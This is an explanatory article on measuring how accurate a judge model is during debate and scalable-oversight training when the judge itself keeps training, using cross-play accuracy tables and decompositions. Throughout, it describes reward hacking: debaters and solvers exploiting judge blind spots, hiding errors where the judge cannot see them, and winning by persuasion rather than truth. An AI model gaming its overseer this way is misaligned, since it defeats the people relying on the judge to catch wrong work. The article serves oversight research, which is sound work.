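# Measuring oversight progress when the judge itself keeps training

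## Why a judge in training has no fixed yardstick

Debate training trains AI models on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot easily check. Two models, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge, which can be a person or another model. The judge rules for one side, and the training algorithm changes the debaters so that they win more often. Debate training is one of several methods researchers call scalable oversight, meaning ways for a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system.

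*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original debate game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the one point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than compare every destination on Earth. The game relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, telling the truth is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues treat whether it is true as an empirical question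 for each setting, so someone has to measure how often the judge is right.

Recent experiments often use a lopsided version of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind model wrote solutions to maths problems and, in a second role, argued that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r, with deductions for overlong critiques and bad formatting. Without the critic, a single model would still be learning to convince a judge, which raises the same measurement problem. So "debater" can stand for any model that trains on a judge's verdict, including critics and lone solvers.

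Irving and colleagues designed debate for situations where nobody has the right answer. But experimenters mostly pick questions whose answers they know, keep those answers out of training, and use them only to score the judge.

### Judge accuracy, win rate and reward

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's rulings that match the truth. A debater's win rate is the share of debates the judge awards to it, rightly or wrongly. Reward is the number the training algorithm pushes up, and it is usually based on the verdict with other terms added.

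The difference between the judge's accuracy and a debater's win rate is easiest to see when the debater faces a copy of itself. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, use debates in which each side defends one of two answers. They average the win rate over both assignments of sides because some answers are easier to defend. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability α. A debater facing its copy then wins with probability α when it holds the right answer and 1 − α when it holds the wrong one. Leaving aside any advantage from speaking order, the average is 50% for any α, whether the judge is right 55% or 95% of the time.

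With a solver and a critic the two numbers can come apart in more ways. Write p for the share of solutions that are right, t for the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, and f for the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Then:

solver's win rate = p·t + (1 − p)·f

judge accuracy = p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

If 70% of the solutions are right and the judge is perfect, the solver wins 70% of the time and judge accuracy is 100%. If only half the solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, the solver still wins 70% of the time (0.30 + 0.40), but judge accuracy is only 40% (0.30 + 0.10), below the 50% expected from random guessing.

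Reward can diverge from both. Under the rules that Kenton and colleagues used, a critic that learns to respect the word limit earns more reward without changing any votes. They use "accuracy" for the solver's share of right final answers, p, and grade the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well verdicts correlate with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient is more informative than the share of correct verdicts when most solutions are right. If 90% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones.

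### What freezing the judge buys

A frozen judge keeps the same weights and instructions for the whole training run, so as long as the questions stay comparable, any change in its accuracy beyond sampling noise comes from the debaters.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels, then fixed it as the judge. Given six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Next, two players who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The classifier was the same in both conditions, so the rise came from the players' choice of pixels.

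A fixed instrument need not be accurate, though. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy still shows whether someone has put on weight, because its error is the same for everybody. A frozen judge's error depends on the input, and debaters in training search for the inputs where it is largest. In the digit game, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on eights and nines. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. So a frozen judge can get steadily worse at its job without changing at all. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, reward rose while the judge's correlation with the truth fell. Freezing the judge does make the cause of such a decline clear.

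### Why developers train the judge anyway

The decline is a reason to update the judge. A model is reward hacking when it gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task any better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces much of this to distribution shift, in which training moves the model towards outputs unlike those on which the judge was reliable. A judge that trains on the new outputs has at least some chance of staying reliable.

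A frozen judge can also stop being useful for training. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model sets tasks, another answers them and a judge scores the answers. Once the answers differ only in ways the judge cannot detect, its scores provide no further training signal. The paper reports that progress under a frozen judge levelled off after about three rounds.

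But the judge has to learn from something. Irving and colleagues considered training the judge and debaters together in the digit game and rejected the idea as "particularly bad as a test of debate". Such training assumes the truth is known during the game, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge.

More training is not by itself evidence that a judge has improved, because the substitute for the truth it trains on can be poor. Chu and colleagues wanted to avoid training the judge on its own opinions, so they gave it pairs of answers and assumed which was better based on where each came from. For instance, they assumed that an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks would beat one written in one go. When an outside model compared these pairs, the assembled answer won only 21.1% of the time in the first round and did not pass 50% until the fourth. Their other kind of pair,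 which ranked the solver's answer above the task-setter's, agreed with the outside model 87.9% of the time in the first round. Still, for three rounds, a good part of the judge's training data mostly ranked the worse answer higher.

### Training together or in turns

A co-trained judge is one that developers update during the same run as the debaters. Some developers update both at the same time. In *V1* (2026), a single model learns to write solutions and to compare them, and each training step uses the same batch of solutions for both. The verifier, as the paper calls its judge, therefore always trains on what the current solver produces. If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the solver can drift into empty or trivially wrong outputs, because the verifier earns high reward by marking them wrong, which is easy. The verifier's score then rises without the model learning anything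 useful. *V1* addresses this by training verification only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution.

When a model judges its own outputs during training, each update to the model also changes the judge. *What Is Missing* (2026) contrasts a "moving judge", the model in training, with a "fixed judge", a frozen copy of it. The paper's hypothesis is that the fixed judge may make training more stable, even if it is weaker, because the moving judge keeps changing the target.

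Other methods train the models in turns. In *RL Tango* (2025), the generator and the verifier take turns training, each for a set number of steps. Chu and colleagues give the task-setter 5 steps, the solver 15 and the judge 8 in every round. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also trains in rounds, but restarts the models in training from their base versions each round, so a later judge is not a continuation of the earlier one.

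Whether scores can be compared depends on the training schedule. In an alternating run, the judge is frozen while the debaters train, so scores from that phase are comparable with one another, but not with scores given after the judge has trained again. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe a system that evolves coding agents together with the reviewers that grade them, freezing each reviewer for a stretch of the search called an epoch. When a better reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, on the grounds that keeping or rescaling those scores would mix two yardsticks. They note that the leading agent's review score may jump at such a boundary even though the agent hasn't changed. Simultaneous training has no such boundaries, because the judge changes a little at every step.

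### The Red Queen effect

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used her in 1973 to explain why groups of species seem to go extinct at a constant rate, however long they have had to adapt. Their predators, prey and competitors adapt too. If foxes and rabbits both get faster, the foxes catch about as many rabbits as before.

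Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, applied the idea to computer simulations in which two populations evolve against each other. Each population's score depends on opponents that are also changing, so an observer who has only those scores cannot tell whether the system is progressing, cycling or drifting at random. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of such scores over time "effectively meaningless".

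Judge accuracy is a somewhat better measure than those scores because it compares the judge's verdicts with the truth, which doesn't change. But how hard the truth is to see varies with what the debater does.

Suppose a solver submits 100 solutions at the start of training, 50 right and 50 wrong. The judge accepts all the right ones, rejects 20 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 30, so its accuracy is 70%. At the end of training, the final judge rules on 100 new solutions from the final solver, and the counts are the same.

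Perhaps the updates were too small to matter, so the judge is effectively unchanged and still misses the same kinds of mistakes.

Or both sides got better at the game. Early on, the wrong solutions contained plain arithmetic slips, of which the judge missed 30. It then learned to check arithmetic and would now catch all 50. Meanwhile the solver learned to put its errors somewhere harder to find, say in an assumption that it never justifies, and the judge catches 20 of those. The early judge would have caught none, so on the late solutions it would score only 50%. (Better at the game does not mean more truthful. The solver is wrong exactly as often as before.)

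Another possibility is that the judge and the solver both changed without either improving. The early judge caught arithmetic slips but accepted any theorem the solver cited, and 30 of the 50 wrong solutions cited invented theorems. During training, the judge learned to spot invented theorems but stopped checking arithmetic. The solver changed too, and 30 of its wrong solutions now contain arithmetic slips, which the late judge misses, while the other 20 cite invented theorems, which it catches. The early judge would score 80% on the late solutions and the late judge would score 80% on the early ones, so neither is better. If the solver later goes back to inventing theorems, the pair will have started to cycle.

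Win rate and reward can't distinguish between these stories. In each, the judge accepts 80 of the 100 solutions at both the start and the end, so the solver's win rate stays at 80% and a reward based on the verdicts stays at 0.8. A changing win rate would hardly be easier to interpret, since it rises when the solver's answers improve, when its wrong answers become more persuasive, and when the judge becomes more lenient. Kenton and colleagues warn that even with a frozen judge, the win rate in self-play can stay stable while both players change their strategies. Bader-Natal and Pollack state in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that results from different generations are comparable only if one of the two sides stays constant. The training log of a co-trained judge doesn't meet this condition, because both the judge and the solver change.

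## Separating the judge's gain from the debater's change

If developers save checkpoints, which are copies of each model from different points in a training run, they can hold either the judge or the debater fixed after the run ends. They can have a late judge rule on an early debater's arguments, or an early judge on a late debater's, even though those versions were never paired in training.

Write A(i, j) for the accuracy of judge checkpoint i on the output of debater checkpoint j. Reedi and colleagues define judge accuracy in much the same way, as a function of both the debater and the judge. With one early and one late checkpoint of each model, numbered 0 and 1, the accuracy table has four cells:

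| | Early debater (0) | Late debater (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early judge (0) | A(0,0) | A(0,1) |
| Late judge (1) | A(1,0) | A(1,1) |

Researchers who simulate evolution have long used tables like this. Bader-Natal and Pollack trace them to a 1995 paper by D. Cliff and G. F. Miller, which set the generations of one population against those of its opponents.

### Reading the table in parts

Most measurements fill in only some of the cells. A training log contains the diagonal, A(0,0), A(1,1) and so on, where each judge is paired with the debater from the same point in training.

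Something like the Red Queen effect appears in votes on the website Chatbot Arena, where voters became harder to please as the models improved. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and then pick the better one, call it a tie or vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that "both are bad" took 19.4% of the votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. On pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen of those pairs met often in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Votes on Chatbot Arena have no answer key, so these figures show a change in the voters' harshness,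 not their accuracy. In 2024 the voters' preference for the stronger model of a pair showed no trend. Harsher voting still cancelled out the models' improvement in the way the Red Queen effect describes, and Chen and colleagues could detect this only because they held the models fixed.

A frozen reference judge, which developers keep outside the training loop, supplies one row of the table. The judge is the same in every cell of that row, and the debater changes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a small real example. It tests reward models that judge from recordings of interactions, and it varies how the recordings are collected. One reward model agreed with the benchmark's preferences 67.95% of the time on recordings from a simple heuristic method and 68.85% on recordings from an iterative one, a difference that comes from the recordings because the reward model was the same.

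A fixed set of old transcripts gives a column, in which the material stays the same and the judge changes. Companies often have a judge model monitor their AI product, and when the scores fall, they can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge's provider changed the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a column to tell these apart. The current judge regularly grades a set of items that people have already graded. The items and the human grades never change, so apart from chance, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its grades and the human ones. When Li swapped one version of a judge for another, the method traced the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs, but the prompt also set off false alarms about the product.

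A column may compare judges on material unlike anything the debater now produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about reward model benchmarks, where accuracy can mislead when the model in training produces substantially different outputs. This is normal with a co-trained judge. Chu and colleagues found that training their judge alongside the solver also improved its results on RM-Bench, an independent benchmark. But their main aim was a judge suited to the latest solver, rather than a generally strong one. Comparing A(1,1) with A(0,1) addresses that aim because it compares the new judge with the old one on what the solver produces now.

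Cross-play, which pairs models that did not train together, fills in the whole table. This takes little extra compute if the judge only reads finished transcripts, because the extra cells need no new debates. With 500 questions, the four cells take 1,000 debates and 2,000 verdicts, and half of those verdicts are for the diagonal cells. If the judge asks questions during the debate, each pairing needs new debates because the questions affect the transcript. Tables with many checkpoints can also reveal patterns, such as cycles, that four cells can't show.

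### Two ways to split one change

Suppose accuracy in the log moves from A(0,0) to A(1,1). To divide the change between the judge and the debater, replace one model at a time. If the judge goes first, the route passes through A(1,0):

A(1,1) − A(0,0) = [A(1,0) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(1,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the judge while keeping the early debater. The second is the effect of then changing the debater while keeping the late judge.

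If the debater goes first, the route passes through A(0,1):

A(1,1) − A(0,0) = [A(0,1) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(0,1)]

The first bracket is now the effect of changing the debater while keeping the early judge, and the second is the effect of changing the judge while keeping the late debater.

Both equations are exact, since the middle cell cancels. But they can give the judge different amounts of credit. The difference is the interaction:

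I = [A(1,1) − A(0,1)] − [A(1,0) − A(0,0)]

The estimate of the judge's gain is the same whether we change the judge or the debater first only if changing the judge has the same effect with the old and new debaters. The training run gives no reason to prefer either order, because the two models changed together.

Bank analysts have the same problem when they explain why two forecasts differ by swapping the inputs one after another. As *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) sets out, every order of swaps accounts for the whole gap, yet the amount that each input receives can change materially with the order. The paper's order-independent alternative averages over all the orders. The result is the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. A judge and a debater allow only two orders, so the averages are short:

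judge part = ½ { [A(1,0) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(0,1)] }

debater part = ½ { [A(0,1) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(1,0)] }

The two parts add up to A(1,1) − A(0,0), and each of them contains half of the interaction.

Sharing the interaction equally is a convention, and it can look odd. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) work through a formula in which one variable has no effect unless a second is also present, yet the average still credits the first with half of their joint effect. They defend the method because it is the only one with four properties they consider important, including that the contributions add up to the total and don't depend on the order.

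### What the interaction measures

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a closely related split in 1955. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains that she wanted to know why two populations have different death rates. Part of the difference may come from composition, for instance because one population is older, and part may come from different death rates among people of the same age. Kitagawa weighted each part by the simple average of the two populations.

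Her formula carries over to judges if the debater's outputs take the place of the population. Sort the outputs into kinds k, such as right solutions, wrong ones with arithmetic slips and wrong ones that cite invented theorems. Let w_j(k) be the share of debater j's outputs that are of kind k, and a_i(k) the accuracy of judge i on that kind. If the kinds are fine enough that it makes no difference to the judge which debater produced an output, then A(i, j) is the sum over k of w_j(k)·a_i(k), and the split becomes:

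judge part = Σ ½[w_0(k) + w_1(k)] · [a_1(k) − a_0(k)]

debater part = Σ ½[a_0(k) + a_1(k)] · [w_1(k) − w_0(k)]

I = Σ [w_1(k) − w_0(k)] · [a_1(k) − a_0(k)]

As the last line shows, the interaction is positive when the judge gained most on the kinds of output the debater began producing more often, the result one hopes for when a judge trains on current output. It is negative when the debater moved towards the judge's new blind spots.

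In the earlier example of invented theorems and arithmetic slips, A(0,0), A(1,0), A(0,1) and A(1,1) are .70, .80, .80 and .70. Both parts are zero and the interaction is −.20. A pair in which nothing had changed would also have two zero parts, but its interaction would be zero too. Kitagawa had a three-part version with the interaction as a separate term. Calculating the interaction takes no further measurements, so there is little reason not to report it.

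### Three invented cases

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | A(0,0) | A(1,0) | A(0,1) | A(1,1) | Judge part | Debater part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gain | .70 | .80 | .58 | .70 | +.11 | −.11 | +.02 |
| Traded strengths | .70 | .60 | .58 | .70 | +.01 | −.01 | +.22 |
| Easier debater | .70 | .70 | .80 | .80 | .00 | +.10 | .00 |

In the hidden gain case, logged accuracy is 70% at both ends of the run. But the late judge beats the early one by 10 points on the early debater and by 12 on the late one, so the judge part is the average, +.11. The debater became harder to judge by the same amount. A developer with only the log might well give up on training the judge, even though the early judge would get only 58% on the late debater, compared with the late judge's 70%.

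The traded-strengths case has the same flat log as the hidden-gain case and differs from it only in A(1,0), which is now .60. The late judge is still 12 points better than the early one on the late debater, but it is 10 points worse on the early debater. The judge's contribution is −.10 if the judge is changed first and +.12 if the debater is changed first, so even its sign depends on the order. The average, +.01, suggests that the judge hardly changed, but the interaction of +.22 shows that it gave up one skill for another. A developer comparing the two judges would conclude that the judge had got worse if they used only old transcripts, and better if they used only new ones. Whether the lost skill matters depends on how likely the debater is to go back to its old arguments.

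With the easier debater, logged accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The late judge does no better than the early one on either debater, so the whole rise comes from the debater, though it could be mistaken for a success of judge training. The debater's arguments may have become clearer, but a judge that accepts every answer would produce the same numbers if the solver's share of right answers rose from 70% to 80%.

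### What the two parts leave open

The debater part combines the effects of better answers, clearer arguments, more skilful deception and any other change in the debater's output, so it doesn't identify a cause.

The judge part has a similar problem. Suppose half of the solutions are right. The early judge accepts 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so it is 70% accurate. The late judge accepts 92% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it is 81% accurate. Accuracy rises by 11 points even though the late judge accepts 50% more wrong solutions. Computing the split separately for right and wrong solutions would show this.

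Averages can also hide changes in how a judge scores individual items. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Judged by its average score, Mistral-Small became more lenient between versions 3.1 and 3.2. But the newer version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so the problem was in converting them to scores. Even between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, where Zhang and Yang class the change as mostly a uniform shift, 37% of the top proposals changed. The individual verdicts are therefore worth keeping along with the four averages.

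A(0,1) measures the early judge's accuracy against a debater that learned to win against a series of later judges, so it is not the accuracy developers would have had if they had never trained the judge. With the early judge frozen, the debater would have spent the whole run learning to exploit that judge's particular weaknesses, and accuracy might have ended well below A(0,1). For the same reason, a late judge that does well against both debaters in the table can still fail against another, such as one trained specifically to fool it. A judge part as small as +.01 could easily be sampling error.

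### The JET experiment

*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) reports a real comparison of this kind, with shopping programs instead of debaters. The programs use a language model to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and earn a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase fits the request. The judges don't see the reward and must estimate it from a record of the session.

One judge followed a fixed rubric. The other was "evolved" over 20 rounds, in which a code-writing model proposed changes to the judge's program and the search favoured versions with less error on clothing purchases whose rewards were known. Teng and colleagues then froze both judges and used each to guide the development of a separate shopping program for other goods. Both judges scored the same 500 sessions from each of the two resulting programs. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is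 the average distance between the estimate and the true reward.

| | Program guided by the fixed-rubric judge | Program guided by the evolved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rubric judge | 0.2377 | 0.2824 |
| Evolved judge | 0.1725 | 0.1811 |

The evolved judge has 27% less error on the first program and 36% less on the second. On the diagonal, where each judge scores the program it guided, error falls by only 0.057. Applying the split to the four cells gives a judge part of −0.083 and a program part of +0.027, so the diagonal understates the evolved judge's advantage by about a third. The program part is positive because the fixed-rubric judge undervalued perfect purchases, by an average of 0.24 for the program it had guided and 0.34 for the other.

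Most sessions ended in partial success, and on these the evolved judge reduced the error by 24.7% for the program guided by the fixed-rubric judge and by 23.4% for the other program. In one session, the program was asked to buy a rug of a certain size and bought one that matched the request except for its size, which earned a true reward of 0.83. The evolved judge estimated 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge identified the wrong size but also faulted the price without basis, and estimated 0.32.

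The fixed-rubric judge was still more accurate on complete failures. Its error was 0.15 for both programs, while the evolved judge's error was 0.30 for the program guided by the fixed-rubric judge and 0.40 for the one it guided itself. The true reward in these sessions is zero, so the evolved judge gave them an average reward of 0.30 or 0.40. Teng and colleagues call this "occasional severe false optimism". Only 37 of the 1,000 sessions were complete failures, so they barely affect the overall averages, but a judge that rewards complete failures is a serious worry in oversight.

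Both judges were frozen while the programs developed, and the fixed-rubric judge was not an earlier version of the evolved one, so the experiment does not compare a co-trained judge before and after training. It also uses only two programs, but Teng and colleagues ran the same cross-scoring on a much larger set, made up of every candidate program from five development runs under each judge. On the candidates guided by the fixed-rubric judge, that judge's error was 0.2252 and the evolved judge's was 0.1682. On the candidates guided by the evolved judge, the errors were 0.2239 and 0.1843 respectively. The judge part again favours the evolved judge, at −0.048, but the interaction has the opposite sign from the two-program comparison. The evolved judge's advantage was larger on the program it had guided in that comparison (0.101 against 0.065), but smaller on the candidates it had guided in the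 larger set (0.040 against 0.057).

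## Testing the judge against held-out ground truth

Before training starts, developers set aside questions with known answers, say 1,000 maths problems, to fill in an accuracy table. They train neither the debater nor the judge on these problems. At each checkpoint, the current debater works on them under the same settings as in training, and the judge rules on the output without seeing the answer key. A script then checks whether each of the debater's final answers matches the key and whether the judge's verdict agrees with that result.

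Each output falls into one of four groups: right and accepted, right and rejected, wrong and accepted, or wrong and rejected. Keeping all four counts is useful because the share of correct verdicts alone can be misleading.

### Error rates

As before, p is the share of solutions that are correct, t is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate), and f is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The false-negative rate, 1 − t, is the share of correct solutions that the judge rejects.

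A judge's accuracy depends on the share of solutions that are right, which usually rises as a solver trains. If that share is p, and the judge accepts a fraction t of right solutions and f of wrong ones, its accuracy is p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f). A judge that accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones is 75% accurate when half of the solutions are right and 84% accurate when 80% are. Its accuracy rises even though the judge hasn't changed, because it is better at grading right solutions than wrong ones and more of the solutions it grades are right.

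The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used, corrects for some of this. If a is the acceptance rate, p·t + (1 − p)·f, the coefficient is:

MCC = (t − f) · √[ p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)) ]

For the same judge, the coefficient is 0.52 when half of the solutions are right and 0.50 when 80% are, but only 0.33 when 95% are. A drop late in a run may therefore only mean that the solver now gets nearly everything right. Reporting t and f separately avoids this problem, since neither changes merely because there are fewer wrong answers. They can still change when the debater does, for instance if its wrong answers become harder to spot.

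### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the acceptance rate minus the solver's true accuracy, p. Substituting the formula for the acceptance rate gives:

a − p = p·t + (1 − p)·f − p = (1 − p)·f − p·(1 − t)

The first term is the share of all solutions that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. If the gap grows during training, the solver's acceptance rate is rising faster than its accuracy, which is an observable sign of reward hacking.

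The two kinds of error can cancel, so an inaccurate judge can have a gap of zero. The judge in the example has a gap of +25 points when 30% of the solutions are right, +15 when half are, and zero when 80% are. Even at 80%, it still accepts 40% of wrong solutions. Someone watching the gap close over the run might well conclude that the judge was improving.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report enough figures to calculate the gap for a real run. They trained a small model on maths problems that it mostly failed, with a much larger frozen model as the judge. For each solution, the judge gave a probability that the final answer was right. Only 17% of the answers were right. If a probability above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the judge accepted 65% of the right answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Using 9.5% for the wrong answers, the gap is 0.83 × 0.095 − 0.17 ×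 0.35, or about +0.02. The gap is small, but the judge's accuracy works out at 86%, only three percentage points above what it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

The judge's probabilities averaged 0.28, 11 points above the true share of right answers. Its yes-or-no verdicts were about right on average, but using its probabilities as the reward would make the average reward much too high.

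For judges that give probabilities, a common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the outputs into bins, often ten, by the judge's probability, and takes the difference in each bin between the average probability and the share of outputs that were right. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. It was 0.11 in this run. A judge that gives every answer the same probability, equal to the overall share of right answers, has a calibration error of zero but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also measured AUROC, which is how often the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, so the judge still usually scored right answers above wrong ones even though its probabilities were too high.

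### A fixed benchmark: J-Zero

A fixed benchmark tests every judge checkpoint on the same answers, so its results fill one column of the accuracy table. J-Zero, a system in which one model sets tasks, another solves them and a judge scores the solutions, is a good example of how much can be learned from such a column.

The judge in J-Zero starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an off-the-shelf reward model that gives each answer a score. At the end of every round, Chu and colleagues train it further on equal numbers of the two kinds of answer pair described earlier, made by the latest task-setter and solver. If s⁺ is the judge's score for the answer labelled better and s⁻ its score for the other, training minimises:

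loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, σ(s⁺ − s⁻) is the probability that the answer with score s⁺ is better. The loss is small when the judge gives the answer labelled better a much higher score than the other, so each update raises that answer's score relative to the other's. The judge carries its weights over from one round to the next.

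None of this uses RM-Bench, so it can serve as held-out ground truth. Each item is a pair of answers, one known to be better than the other, and Chu and colleagues tested the judge from every round on these pairs. Average accuracy rose in each round, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Accuracy rose by 3.70 points on chat questions, the kind closest to J-Zero's own tasks. It rose by 1.24 points on maths, 0.34 on code and 0.10 on safety, though safety had started at 98.69%.

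The results by difficulty are more informative. In RM-Bench's hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the better answer does. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, which removes about a third of the judge's errors there. Accuracy was flat on pairs of normal difficulty and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on easy pairs. Chu and colleagues consider the drop unimportant because a strong solver rarely writes obviously bad answers, and they point out that a solver can exploit a judge's preference for polished answers. That seems fair, but a judge that had simply started to give style less weight, without getting any better at assessing substance, would also be expected to gain on hard pairs and lose on easy ones.

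With a frozen judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds. The solver ended 1.66 points lower than in the full system on benchmarks with checkable answers (52.72 against 54.38) and 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks (16.37 against 20.81). With a smaller judge, the differences were 0.56 and 2.75 points. Training the judge therefore seems to have helped the solver. But this is only indirect evidence about the judge, and some of it is weak because other language models graded the open-ended tasks and the benchmark averages also determined when training stopped and which checkpoint was reported.

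Neither result gives the judge's accuracy on the current solver's answers. The answers in RM-Bench weren't written to score well with this judge, whereas the solver was trained to do that in every round. The last judge could therefore beat the first by a wide margin on RM-Bench and still miss most of the solver's newest mistakes. Chu and colleagues could have approximated the missing comparison with little extra work. They had checked their training labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which picked the better answer in each pair. Scoring the same pairs with the first and last judges would have given estimates of A(0,1) and A(1,1), with the outside model's choices in place of ground truth.

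The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their own judge with the reward model that J-Zero starts from. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On RM-Bench the reward model did much better, scoring 0.079 against 0.160. On PPE, where the judges had to say whether a single answer from a language model was right, it did worse, with a Brier score of 0.217 against 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.708 against 0.809. PPE puts the reward model at a slight disadvantage, because it was trained to rank answers to the same question, which is also mostly what J-Zero uses it for. Still, its score of 92.61% on RM-Bench is clearly not a general measure of how well it recognises a right answer.

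### Labelling the current debater's output

The alternative, on-policy testing, is to label what the debater produces now. This takes almost no effort in maths, where a script can check any new answer against the key, but with essays somebody has to grade a new batch at every checkpoint.

Agnihotri and Kapoor did this throughout their main training run, in which the small model was trained on a broader set of maths problems. They checked every training solution against the answer key and logged the result, but did not use it in the reward. This produced 25,600 labelled solutions over 100 training steps. The judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the solver's true accuracy for the whole run, so there was no sign of the solver learning to fool it. A second judge, built on the same underlying model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, was 9 to 13 points too low. The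 calibration error was 0.074 for the first judge and 0.141 for the second. Both had been calibrated on answers from four other models, so the first judge's probabilities carried over fairly well to a new solver.

Both of those judges were frozen, which makes any trend easy to interpret. With a co-trained judge, on-policy labels produce the diagonal of the accuracy table, where the judge and the policy change together, so a trend is again hard to attribute to either one.

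In *RL Tango*, for example, the verifier earns a reward of 1 whenever its verdict on a solution agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller reward for good formatting. This trains it for plain accuracy. Most solutions were incorrect early in training, so the verifier soon learned to call everything incorrect. To prevent this, the developers gave more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer.

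One of the paper's graphs shows the verifier's F1 score on training data rising during training. An F1 score combines two rates, and a judge must do well on both to score highly. The verifier had been learning from the answers to this data, so the graph isn't held-out evidence. The paper has better evidence from a toy task in which the solver joins the last letters of a list of words and a script can check every step. On unseen test data, the verifier's F1 scores improved steadily when both models trained. When only the verifier trained, its scores improved at first but quickly levelled off. When only the solver trained, the frozen verifier's scores still shifted slightly because the solutions were changing.

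The final verifier also scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a fixed benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. The best open reward model in the comparison scored 42.1. This suggests that the verifier learned something beyond its own solver's habits, though one score at the end of training doesn't show how its accuracy changed along the way.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, compared a co-trained verifier with a frozen one on current output. They trained a model without an answer key, using its majority answers as labels. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the solver developed, while the co-trained verifier's fell. But each verifier had trained its own solver, so by the end they were judging different solvers, and part of the co-trained verifier's advantage may be that its solver wrote solutions that were easier to judge. That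 solver also scored higher on the AIME 2025 maths competition, at 18.2% against 9.8%, and a change in p alone can change an error rate.

Where an answer key has already labelled the current outputs, getting A(0,1) as well costs only the earlier judge's verdicts.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that a more accurate judge is a better one to train with. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) test this assumption at large scale in creative writing.

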